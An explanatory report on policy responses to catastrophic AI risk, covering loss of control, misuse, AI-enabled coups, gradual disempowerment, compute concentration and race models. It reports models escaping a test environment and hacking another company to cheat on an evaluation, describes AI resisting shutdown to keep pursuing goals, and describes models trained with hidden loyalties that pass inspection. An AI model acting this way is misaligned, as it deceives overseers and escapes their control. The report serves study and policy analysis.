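# Policy responses to catastrophic risks from advanced AI: concentrated power, speed of development and whether the course is inevitable

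## The risks and the main kinds of response

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, planning or programming. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to respond to the risk that its most advanced forms will cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society. Some want to slow the technology down or ban its most powerful forms. Others want to build it before their rivals do, or to make society more resilient. These proposals reflect different views of how a catastrophe would happen, how likely it is, and whether anyone could still prevent it.

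### Terms the debate relies on

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which developers do not set by hand. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a huge number of examples. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both training and inference use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic.

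Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. This cost is one reason why few companies make frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Developers can also improve a model's performance in mathematics, programming and science by giving it more compute at inference to work through intermediate steps. A rule that limited only training would not cover that source of ability.

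Some companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers and poorer users gain a lot from this, but developers cannot recall published weights, and users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run it unmonitored.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Training shapes those goals only indirectly, and a system can seem to have the right ones for a long time before it goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not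 after the coin was moved.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international assessment, sets a higher bar for AGI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), where it has to match a human expert at basically any cognitive task. He also thinks the danger could start before AI reaches that level. If a system equalled the best humans at AI research alone, one company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once and use them to build its successors.

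### Four routes to catastrophe

The first route is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say this requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity. The usual argument that a system might have this tendency is that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so even an innocent instruction could lead it to resist control. Bengio adds that bargains between people or countries hold only while neither side is sure of defeating the other, and humans could not count on such a balance with a superintelligence.

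A small example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. All three conditions were present on a small scale. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged, from evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. The break-in casts some doubt on that judgement, although an intrusion during a test falls far short of a system that nobody can shut down.

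People could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI does what it is told. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, hoping to bring about the end of the world. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the attack as evidence that some people already want to kill on a vast scale and have been limited by skill. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. It is hard to say how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in materials and laboratory work. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

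Cyberattacks are the other main form of misuse. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. This skill can help the owner of a power grid protect it or help an attacker bring it down. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more.

War between states is a third route. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition will push armed forces to hand decisions to automated weapons that react in seconds, so that an accident escalates before any human can step in. They recall an incident during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 when a human did step in. The captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine, under depth charges and out of radio contact, both consented to fire a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

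The last route is the capture of power by people, either suddenly or by degrees. A government could use AI to read every citizen's messages and identify likely protest organisers before they have organised anything. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this sort of censorship and surveillance could make a concentration of power irreversible. A gradual capture can begin with elected governments. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Without that condition, the experts expected little change.

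Loss of control is mainly a failure of alignment, but the other routes to catastrophe remain even if AI does exactly what its owner wants. Bengio therefore separates the control problem, how to make advanced AI behave as intended, from the coordination problem, how to stop people, companies and governments from abusing it or racing ahead recklessly. He points out that perfect coordination would make the control problem less urgent, since everyone could agree not to build AI they could not control. He wants work on both problems because that level of coordination does not exist.

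### How large experts think the risk is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that this was his personal view, not the company's. He rated the risk from the models available then as low, but was worried about superintelligence, which he said researchers had no plan for aligning. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

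The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Bengio has compared the current path to Russian roulette. Yann LeCun said he was not worried about extinction "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the Hugging Face break-in on leaky, badly designed test environments and thinks such incidents are wholly preventable.

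LeCun's explanation may well be right about July. It is less reassuring about the future, because he also says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and those companies would have to contain later AI systems. Other optimists say that people fixed the Y2K bug and adjusted to nuclear power, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. The Los Angeles Times set out these reasons in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

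Survey estimates of the risk are less alarming than the headlines, but still worrying. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They had to assume either slow progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

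| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, which is a higher figure for a worse event in a shorter time. So people who work on the problem inside a leading company can hold views far from the middle of the wider field. But the survey question covers only the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, so it leaves out a catastrophe that killed 20 million, or one that ended self-government and killed nobody.

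The same panel was much more pessimistic about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction, said 70%, and the general public only 35%. The disagreement about the largest disasters was partly about whether smaller ones would come first and frighten governments into acting.

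An earlier survey, from 2023, produced estimates of a similar size. The AI Impacts *FAQ* on the survey reports that the median answer among thousands of AI researchers was a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparable, and that one of the four wordings of the question produced 10%. All these numbers are judgements about an event without precedent. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (Big Technology, 2026) calls the risk completely unquantifiable and the percentages guesswork made to look like mathematics. That is a fair complaint about any single figure, but it does not show that the risk is small, and policymakers who wait for a proper estimate might not get one before the outcome is settled.

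### The responses, and what divides them

The modern policy debate took off on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It drew 31,810 signatures, but the companies kept training larger models. Later that year Bengio and others signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it; more than 134,000 people have signed. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,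 including some company co-founders, urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed the idea, as Axios reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Senator Bernie Sanders then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which set off the argument about Hubinger's 10%.

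The proposals now on the table fall into six groups.

1. Race to win: a country or company that trusts itself more than its rivals builds the most powerful AI first and uses the lead to set the terms.
2. Pace: developers slow the growth of AI abilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.
3. Pause or ban: developers halt the training of more capable models for a time, or governments forbid superintelligence altogether.
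4. Deter rivals: states threaten to punish or sabotage a competitor's bid for dominance, or deny it the chips it would need.
5. Divide power: laws and institutions keep any one person, company or government from controlling the most advanced AI.
6. Build resilience: societies prepare to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, keeping offline backups and stockpiling vaccines.

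Some of these responses combine easily. Almost nobody objects to resilience, and a state could pace its own companies while deterring a rival's. Racing and pausing are incompatible, and the choice between them depends largely on three disputed claims.

Advanced AI may concentrate power. If it does, it matters enormously who develops it first, and this is the main argument both for racing and for dividing power in advance. Concern about concentrated power also makes safety rules suspect, because some cynics think the biggest companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that keeps out smaller competitors. If instead many countries and companies end up with AI of similar strength, a takeover by any one of them becomes less likely, but misuse becomes harder to police.

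Another claim is that AI is advancing faster than the safeguards against it. People who accept this tend to favour slowing or pausing development, since extra time would then be very valuable. People who reject it see mostly the drawbacks of delay, such as later medical discoveries. Bengio responds that he would accept a later cure for cancer in exchange for better odds of controlling the technology that finds it, but his argument depends on the claim about safeguards.

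The third claim is that nobody can change the course of AI. Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but a company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors, and the United States would fall behind China if it did the same. People who see no way out will see little point in a pause and will focus on winning or on resilience. Governments do have some power over these companies. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But it acted after their release, and restricting who may use a model is much easier than stopping every capable developer from building the next one.

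## How advanced AI could concentrate power

Rulers need soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes, and millions of people to go to work, and any of these groups can refuse. The worry is that advanced AI could do their jobs, which would give rulers less reason to listen to the public. Power could shift suddenly, in a coup, or slowly, as human work loses its value. It could also become concentrated through the market, if a few companies own technology that everyone else depends on.

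### A sudden seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that coups are worth worrying about. In the past, a small group that wanted to seize a country needed the help of a much larger one. A general who orders troops to surround parliament needs them to obey, but some will think the order illegal, have relatives in the crowd, or doubt that the plot will work and want to end up on the winning side. If the general gets through the first day, civil servants still have to turn up for work and engineers have to keep the power on.

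AI could reduce, in stages, the number of people whose cooperation a plotter needs to seize power. Software might first take over staff work, such as writing intelligence reports, planning supplies and watching dissidents. Autonomous weapons might then replace soldiers. The number of people needed would fall from hundreds of thousands to perhaps a few dozen.

Governments have ordinary reasons to replace officials with AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems, as long as someone controls them, do not build their own power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. An honest government would welcome an end to bribery and officials' personal power bases, but officials who defy orders out of conviction are a safeguard against abuse of power.

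Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup more likely, one of which is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow the president's orders, even illegal ones. Each replacement might look like a way to save money, and opponents might not see the pattern until few people were left who could refuse.

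Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to secretly serve one person's interests while behaving normally with everybody else, including a customer such as an army. Inspectors would struggle to find the loyalty because nobody can simply read a model's goals off its weights, and the model could pass every test until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. If the model helped train its successor, it might pass the loyalty on.

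The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Suppose a company's chief executive, or a few officials in a secret government project, can use a model far better than any public one at planning, hacking and persuasion. They could run thousands of copies as a staff of expert strategists, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. They might not need an army at first if they could break into the systems that existing armies rely on.

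Courts and constitutions would still exist during a coup, but courts rely on officials and soldiers to enforce their rulings against a president. Once AI does those jobs, enforcement depends on whether the AI obeys the court or the president, which people decide when they build and train it. An automated army that refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a human one, since nobody could frighten or bribe it.

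The need for physical supplies is a stronger obstacle. A new regime needs fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts, and the workers who provide them can strike. Foreign suppliers can stop shipping chips. But these pressures take weeks or months to have an effect, while a coup can succeed in days. They make it harder to keep power than to seize it, at least until robots can do most physical work.

The plotters would also have to trust the AI completely, because they would have few humans left to keep it in check. If its alignment were faulty, the AI might end up controlling the country instead of them. That risk could deter careful plotters, but reckless ones who went ahead with a misaligned AI would cause the loss of human control that alignment researchers fear.

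These arguments are based on incentives and the history of ordinary coups, since nobody has yet carried out a coup using advanced AI. The risk in a given country depends mostly on how much of its army, police and civil service it has automated. An AI system secretly loyal to a plotter could decide the outcome of a coup if it controlled a fleet of armed drones, but would help little if it only drafted memos.

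### A gradual loss of influence

Citizens could also lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep economies, states and culture roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But much of this influence is unintentional and comes from these systems' need for human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

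A person in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer earns money by doing useful work for others. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers, so they will buy less and businesses will have less reason to make what they want.

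Even a company that wanted to keep its staff would be under pressure to replace them. Its rivals could copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people, but nothing similar for software. Some of the harm comes before automation itself, because students and firms stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have.

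States depend on their citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the judges and clerks who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence did a lot to produce public education and the vote, because governments needed skilled workers and willing armies. It also restrains dictators, since police may stand aside during protests if the regime has badly mistreated their families. AI could weaken all of these restraints at once. Governments would draw revenue from AI profits instead of taxes on wages, automated surveillance would detect protests before they grew, and laws drafted and interpreted by AI might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI of their own.

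Culture has had a similar limit because an ideology needs living believers, so a movement that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems write and pass to one another would not depend on human survival in the same way. This is the most speculative part of the theory, and it is unclear what evidence could settle it today.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already depend less on their citizens than others do. Rentier states, for example, live on income from a resource, usually oil, instead of taxes. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and people who pay no tax have a weaker claim to be heard.

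Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that AGI would put every government and large company in this position. He later developed the idea into a series of essays with Rudolf Laine, whose earlier writing had inspired it. In his view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Drago imagines a firm that hires thousands of junior analysts each year. An AI agent then becomes available that does the work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than an analyst costs. Firms that keep their analysts lose to competitors that replace them. Once this has happened across the economy, schools and training no longer pay for themselves, and the government has less reason to fund them.

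In a made-up state with a budget of 100, taxes on labour at first provide 70. Their share later falls to 20%, either because AI pushes people out of work while the budget stays the same size, or because taxes on AI profits raise the budget to 350 while people earn the same as now. The table shows the effect of a strike that stops a fifth of all work for a year, and of a school programme that costs 5 and raises wages by a tenth. It assumes that taxes on labour rise and fall in step with wages and that nothing else changes.

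| | Labour pays 70% | Labour pays 20%, because wages fell | Labour pays 20%, because AI income grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| Taxes on labour | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Lost in the strike | 14 (14% of budget) | 4 (4% of budget) | 14 (4% of budget) |
| Extra tax from the school programme | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Programme's gain or loss | +2 | −3 | +2 |

Whichever way labour's share falls to 20%, the strike loses most of its force, since a government can withstand a 4% shortfall much more easily than a 14% one. The real change is probably larger, because a strike today also stops the machines and shops that people operate, and a strike in an automated economy might not.

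The school programme, by contrast, depends on wages. If wages have fallen, a government that cares only about money will cancel it. If wages have held up, the programme still makes a profit, and the government might keep it while taking less notice of the parents. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off or get richer while their say over the economy and the state shrinks. They think rapid growth could hide this loss of influence. Even a profitable programme has to compete with other uses of the money. If spending 5 on data centres brought in 10, a treasury minister could argue for building those instead.

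Most rich countries are a long way from depending on corporate taxes as resource states depend on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States, according to Drago. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago suggests watching for the point where ordinary countries' accounts start to look like those of resource states, which would let people check the theory over time.

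Countries rich in oil and other natural resources have fared very differently. They have grown more slowly on average, but Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds the variation more interesting than the average. Norway and Botswana have prospered with their resources, while Nigeria and Venezuela have not. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared two more similar countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people there still live in extreme poverty.

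Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend money on the public to stay in office, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine do not find this reassuring, because a regime that gives in to a threat can break its promises later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make the threat much less credible.

They take more hope from Norway, which had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a free press before it found oil. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. In a 2019 comparison, the economists Masi and Ricciuti similarly found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this effect.

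On that evidence, the countries that lead in AI and have strong institutions ought to cope. But oil left Norway's judges, tax inspectors and police officers in place, with the same reasons as before to refuse a corrupt order, whereas AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers. A country would also never run out of AI, so the incentive that has pushed Saudi Arabia to diversify would be weaker.

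### Elections, redistribution and new jobs

One objection is that people can still vote, and their votes count the same whether or not they pay tax. Retired people cannot strike, but governments in most rich democracies treat them well because so many of them vote. Drago thinks voters in healthy democracies could overcome the intelligence curse, though he doubts that governments are ready.

Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect that elections might survive in form while politicians rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A committee can question officials, but it might need more AI to explain a decision made by many interacting AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer the point about pensioners by saying that pensioners live in countries that still need workers and soldiers, and so have never had to rely on the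 vote alone. Nobody knows how well the vote would work by itself, which is a reason to worry but far from proof that it would fail.

Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state leverage over citizens who live on its payments, while those citizens would lose their leverage over the state. Drago argues that competition makes the problem worse, since a country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. Neither argument shows that redistribution is a mistake. People with a guaranteed income and no work would have less power than people have now, but much more than people with no work and no guaranteed income.

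The economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies, but their influence on one another can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to have similar reasons to lobby against anything that slows the replacement of workers, and more money each year to do so.

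Some jobs may survive because customers want a human. Parents, for example, will probably go on preferring human teachers. Drago agrees but argues that someone still has to pay the teachers, which may not happen if parents have no wages and the government has no financial reason to educate children. This argument is weaker for jobs that serve the rich, who could still pay, but those jobs will not employ a whole population.

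AI progress could also stall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share. If AI stopped improving while companies still needed most of their workers, citizens would keep most of their leverage. Other critics think AI will improve so quickly that coups, propaganda and lobbying will do their damage long before tax receipts matter. Drago and Laine answer that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role, which seems right. Their essays mention propaganda only in passing, as a separate problem. Still, someone who expects very fast progress has good reason to worry about coups first.

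### Who owns the chips and the strongest models

Both stories are about the future. The market for AI is already concentrated, especially in hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Its data do not cover every chip in the world, so the exact share is uncertain. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

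Chips also come from few suppliers. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from chips it designed itself, but the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Nvidia also depends on them. Its four or five biggest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, which used the company's disclosures.

The companies that make the best-known models often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rely on cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's middle estimates of the computing power each company was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.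 The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind could well have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

These figures do not amount to a monopoly, because five large developers compete hard with one another and customers can switch between them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing power was not going to the top laboratories, although it thought their share might become much larger within a few years. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to model developers, could in principle cut off a developer that tried something alarming, but only if they noticed in time and were not part of it.

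AI companies could turn market share into political power if other institutions came to depend on them. Drago expects these companies to become a layer beneath the whole economy, so that a bank, a hospital or a ministry could not work without paying one of them. A company in that position could charge what it liked and would be very hard for a government to punish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the danger is real. In *Our principles* (2026), he describes a future in which a handful of companies controls superintelligence, and promises that OpenAI will resist it. He has also said that fear of losing control of AI could lead people to trade away too much liberty (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, 2026). He has a stake in both points, and OpenAI does not publish the weights of its strongest models.

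### How far the spread of models would help

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that a few companies will keep advanced AI to themselves. In October 2025 the best of them were about three months behind the leading models on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For the period from January 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at four months on its general index of ability, about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

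Other measurements put open models further behind closed ones. In October 2026 the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability that closed models had six or seven months earlier. The UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private result may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to published questions.

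A half-year lead is short by the standards of most industries. Small groups can also use open models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Such models would give capable tools to both criminals and the opponents of a would-be dictator.

But the lead in months doesn't measure how many copies each side can run. If OpenAI and a university with 1,000 H100s used the same model, OpenAI could have run about 1,700 times as many copies on the chips it had at the end of 2025. People with a downloaded model and a rack of servers would find it difficult to match a coup that relied on a huge staff of AI strategists. A lead of a few months could also become a bigger gap in ability if AI began to speed up its own development. And the comparisons cover only models that outsiders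 can test, so they would understate the lead of a company that kept its best system for its own use, as one plotting a coup would.

The supply of open models also depends on a few decisions. SiliconANGLE noted in August 2026 that virtually all the major Chinese AI companies publish their weights, whereas Anthropic had never released an open model. If the Chinese government told its companies to stop, the gap between open and closed models could widen quickly.

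Theft would also spread the strongest models. A model's weights are data, so a spy agency that broke into a company's network could copy them. That would make it harder for a single company or country to get far ahead. But the likely thief is another powerful state with plenty of chips, so two or three actors would hold the technology instead of one, and neither country's citizens would benefit.

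Wider access to AI helps least against a gradual loss of influence. Cheap open models let every employer replace staff, including employers that could never have afforded a contract with OpenAI. These models would prevent AI companies from collecting all the profits, and some people might use them to start businesses, but they would not restore the value of human labour.

Electricity and chips put a firmer limit on what a company can do. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and nobody can hide data centres on that scale or run them without a grid. If a government feared a company, it could cut off electricity to the company's data centres. This dependence on the grid also gives the government a hold over everyone's AI, and citizens would have no comparable way to stop a government that was seizing power.

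## Why companies and states race

A developer can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still hurry to build it, because someone else might build it first. If the winner could gain lasting power over everyone else, losing may look worse than the risk of hurrying. This pressure depends on how bad a rival's victory would be, how much time a developer saves by cutting safety work, and what developers know about one another.

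### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

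In one model of an AI race, a team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

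Suppose there are two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both begin with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. This adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff, because a safe win is worth 1 to the team and a rival's win is worth nothing. The cut also brings a 1% chance of disaster when the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005, because it would have won half the time anyway. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until s reaches 0.5. Half of all wins then end in disaster, so a win is worth only half as much and another cut would lose as much as it gained. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

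The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster for other cases, again with µ equal to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. With full information and an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

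Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The practical advice is to merge projects and reduce hostility between them. The right approach to information is less clear, because Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The teams in their model also choose a safety level once and never react to each other, unlike real competing companies.

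### Competition between companies

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and can at any time change how fast they develop AI. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

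If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race, and if it is high, the firms hold back without any government telling them to. For risks in between, both outcomes are stable, so the same two firms might race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 15% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept in step with safety research. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms are better off if they both hold back once the yearly chance of disaster exceeds about 5%. Below that level they would both rather race, although a 4% yearly chance of catastrophe would horrify most of the public. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

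Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, the opposite of its effect in the older model, because a firm that hides its capabilities can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Their model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies react to one another's releases within months but may keep stronger models for internal use.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which unsafe development always earned more points in any single round. Over the whole race, a player could expect 59 points if both sides were careful and 68 if both were reckless, before accounting for the chance that the accumulated risk wiped out their winnings. Recklessness was therefore better for both until that chance passed about 13%. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice.

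In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This is a reasonable position on misuse, because if criminals can already get a dangerous model from one company, another company's strict safeguards will not stop them. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever other companies have released, so a second poorly controlled system adds to the risk.

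Companies do sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez says that outside testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She thinks pausing will set companies back further in the future. A company that stops for a month today falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research.

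Investors add to the pressure. About 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The employees who asked Washington for a coordinated slowdown in July 2026 said no company would slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with payoffs like these, where A's payoff comes first in each pair.

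| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races, B races for the same reason, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

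In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by copying B. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change, and the same is true if both race. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.

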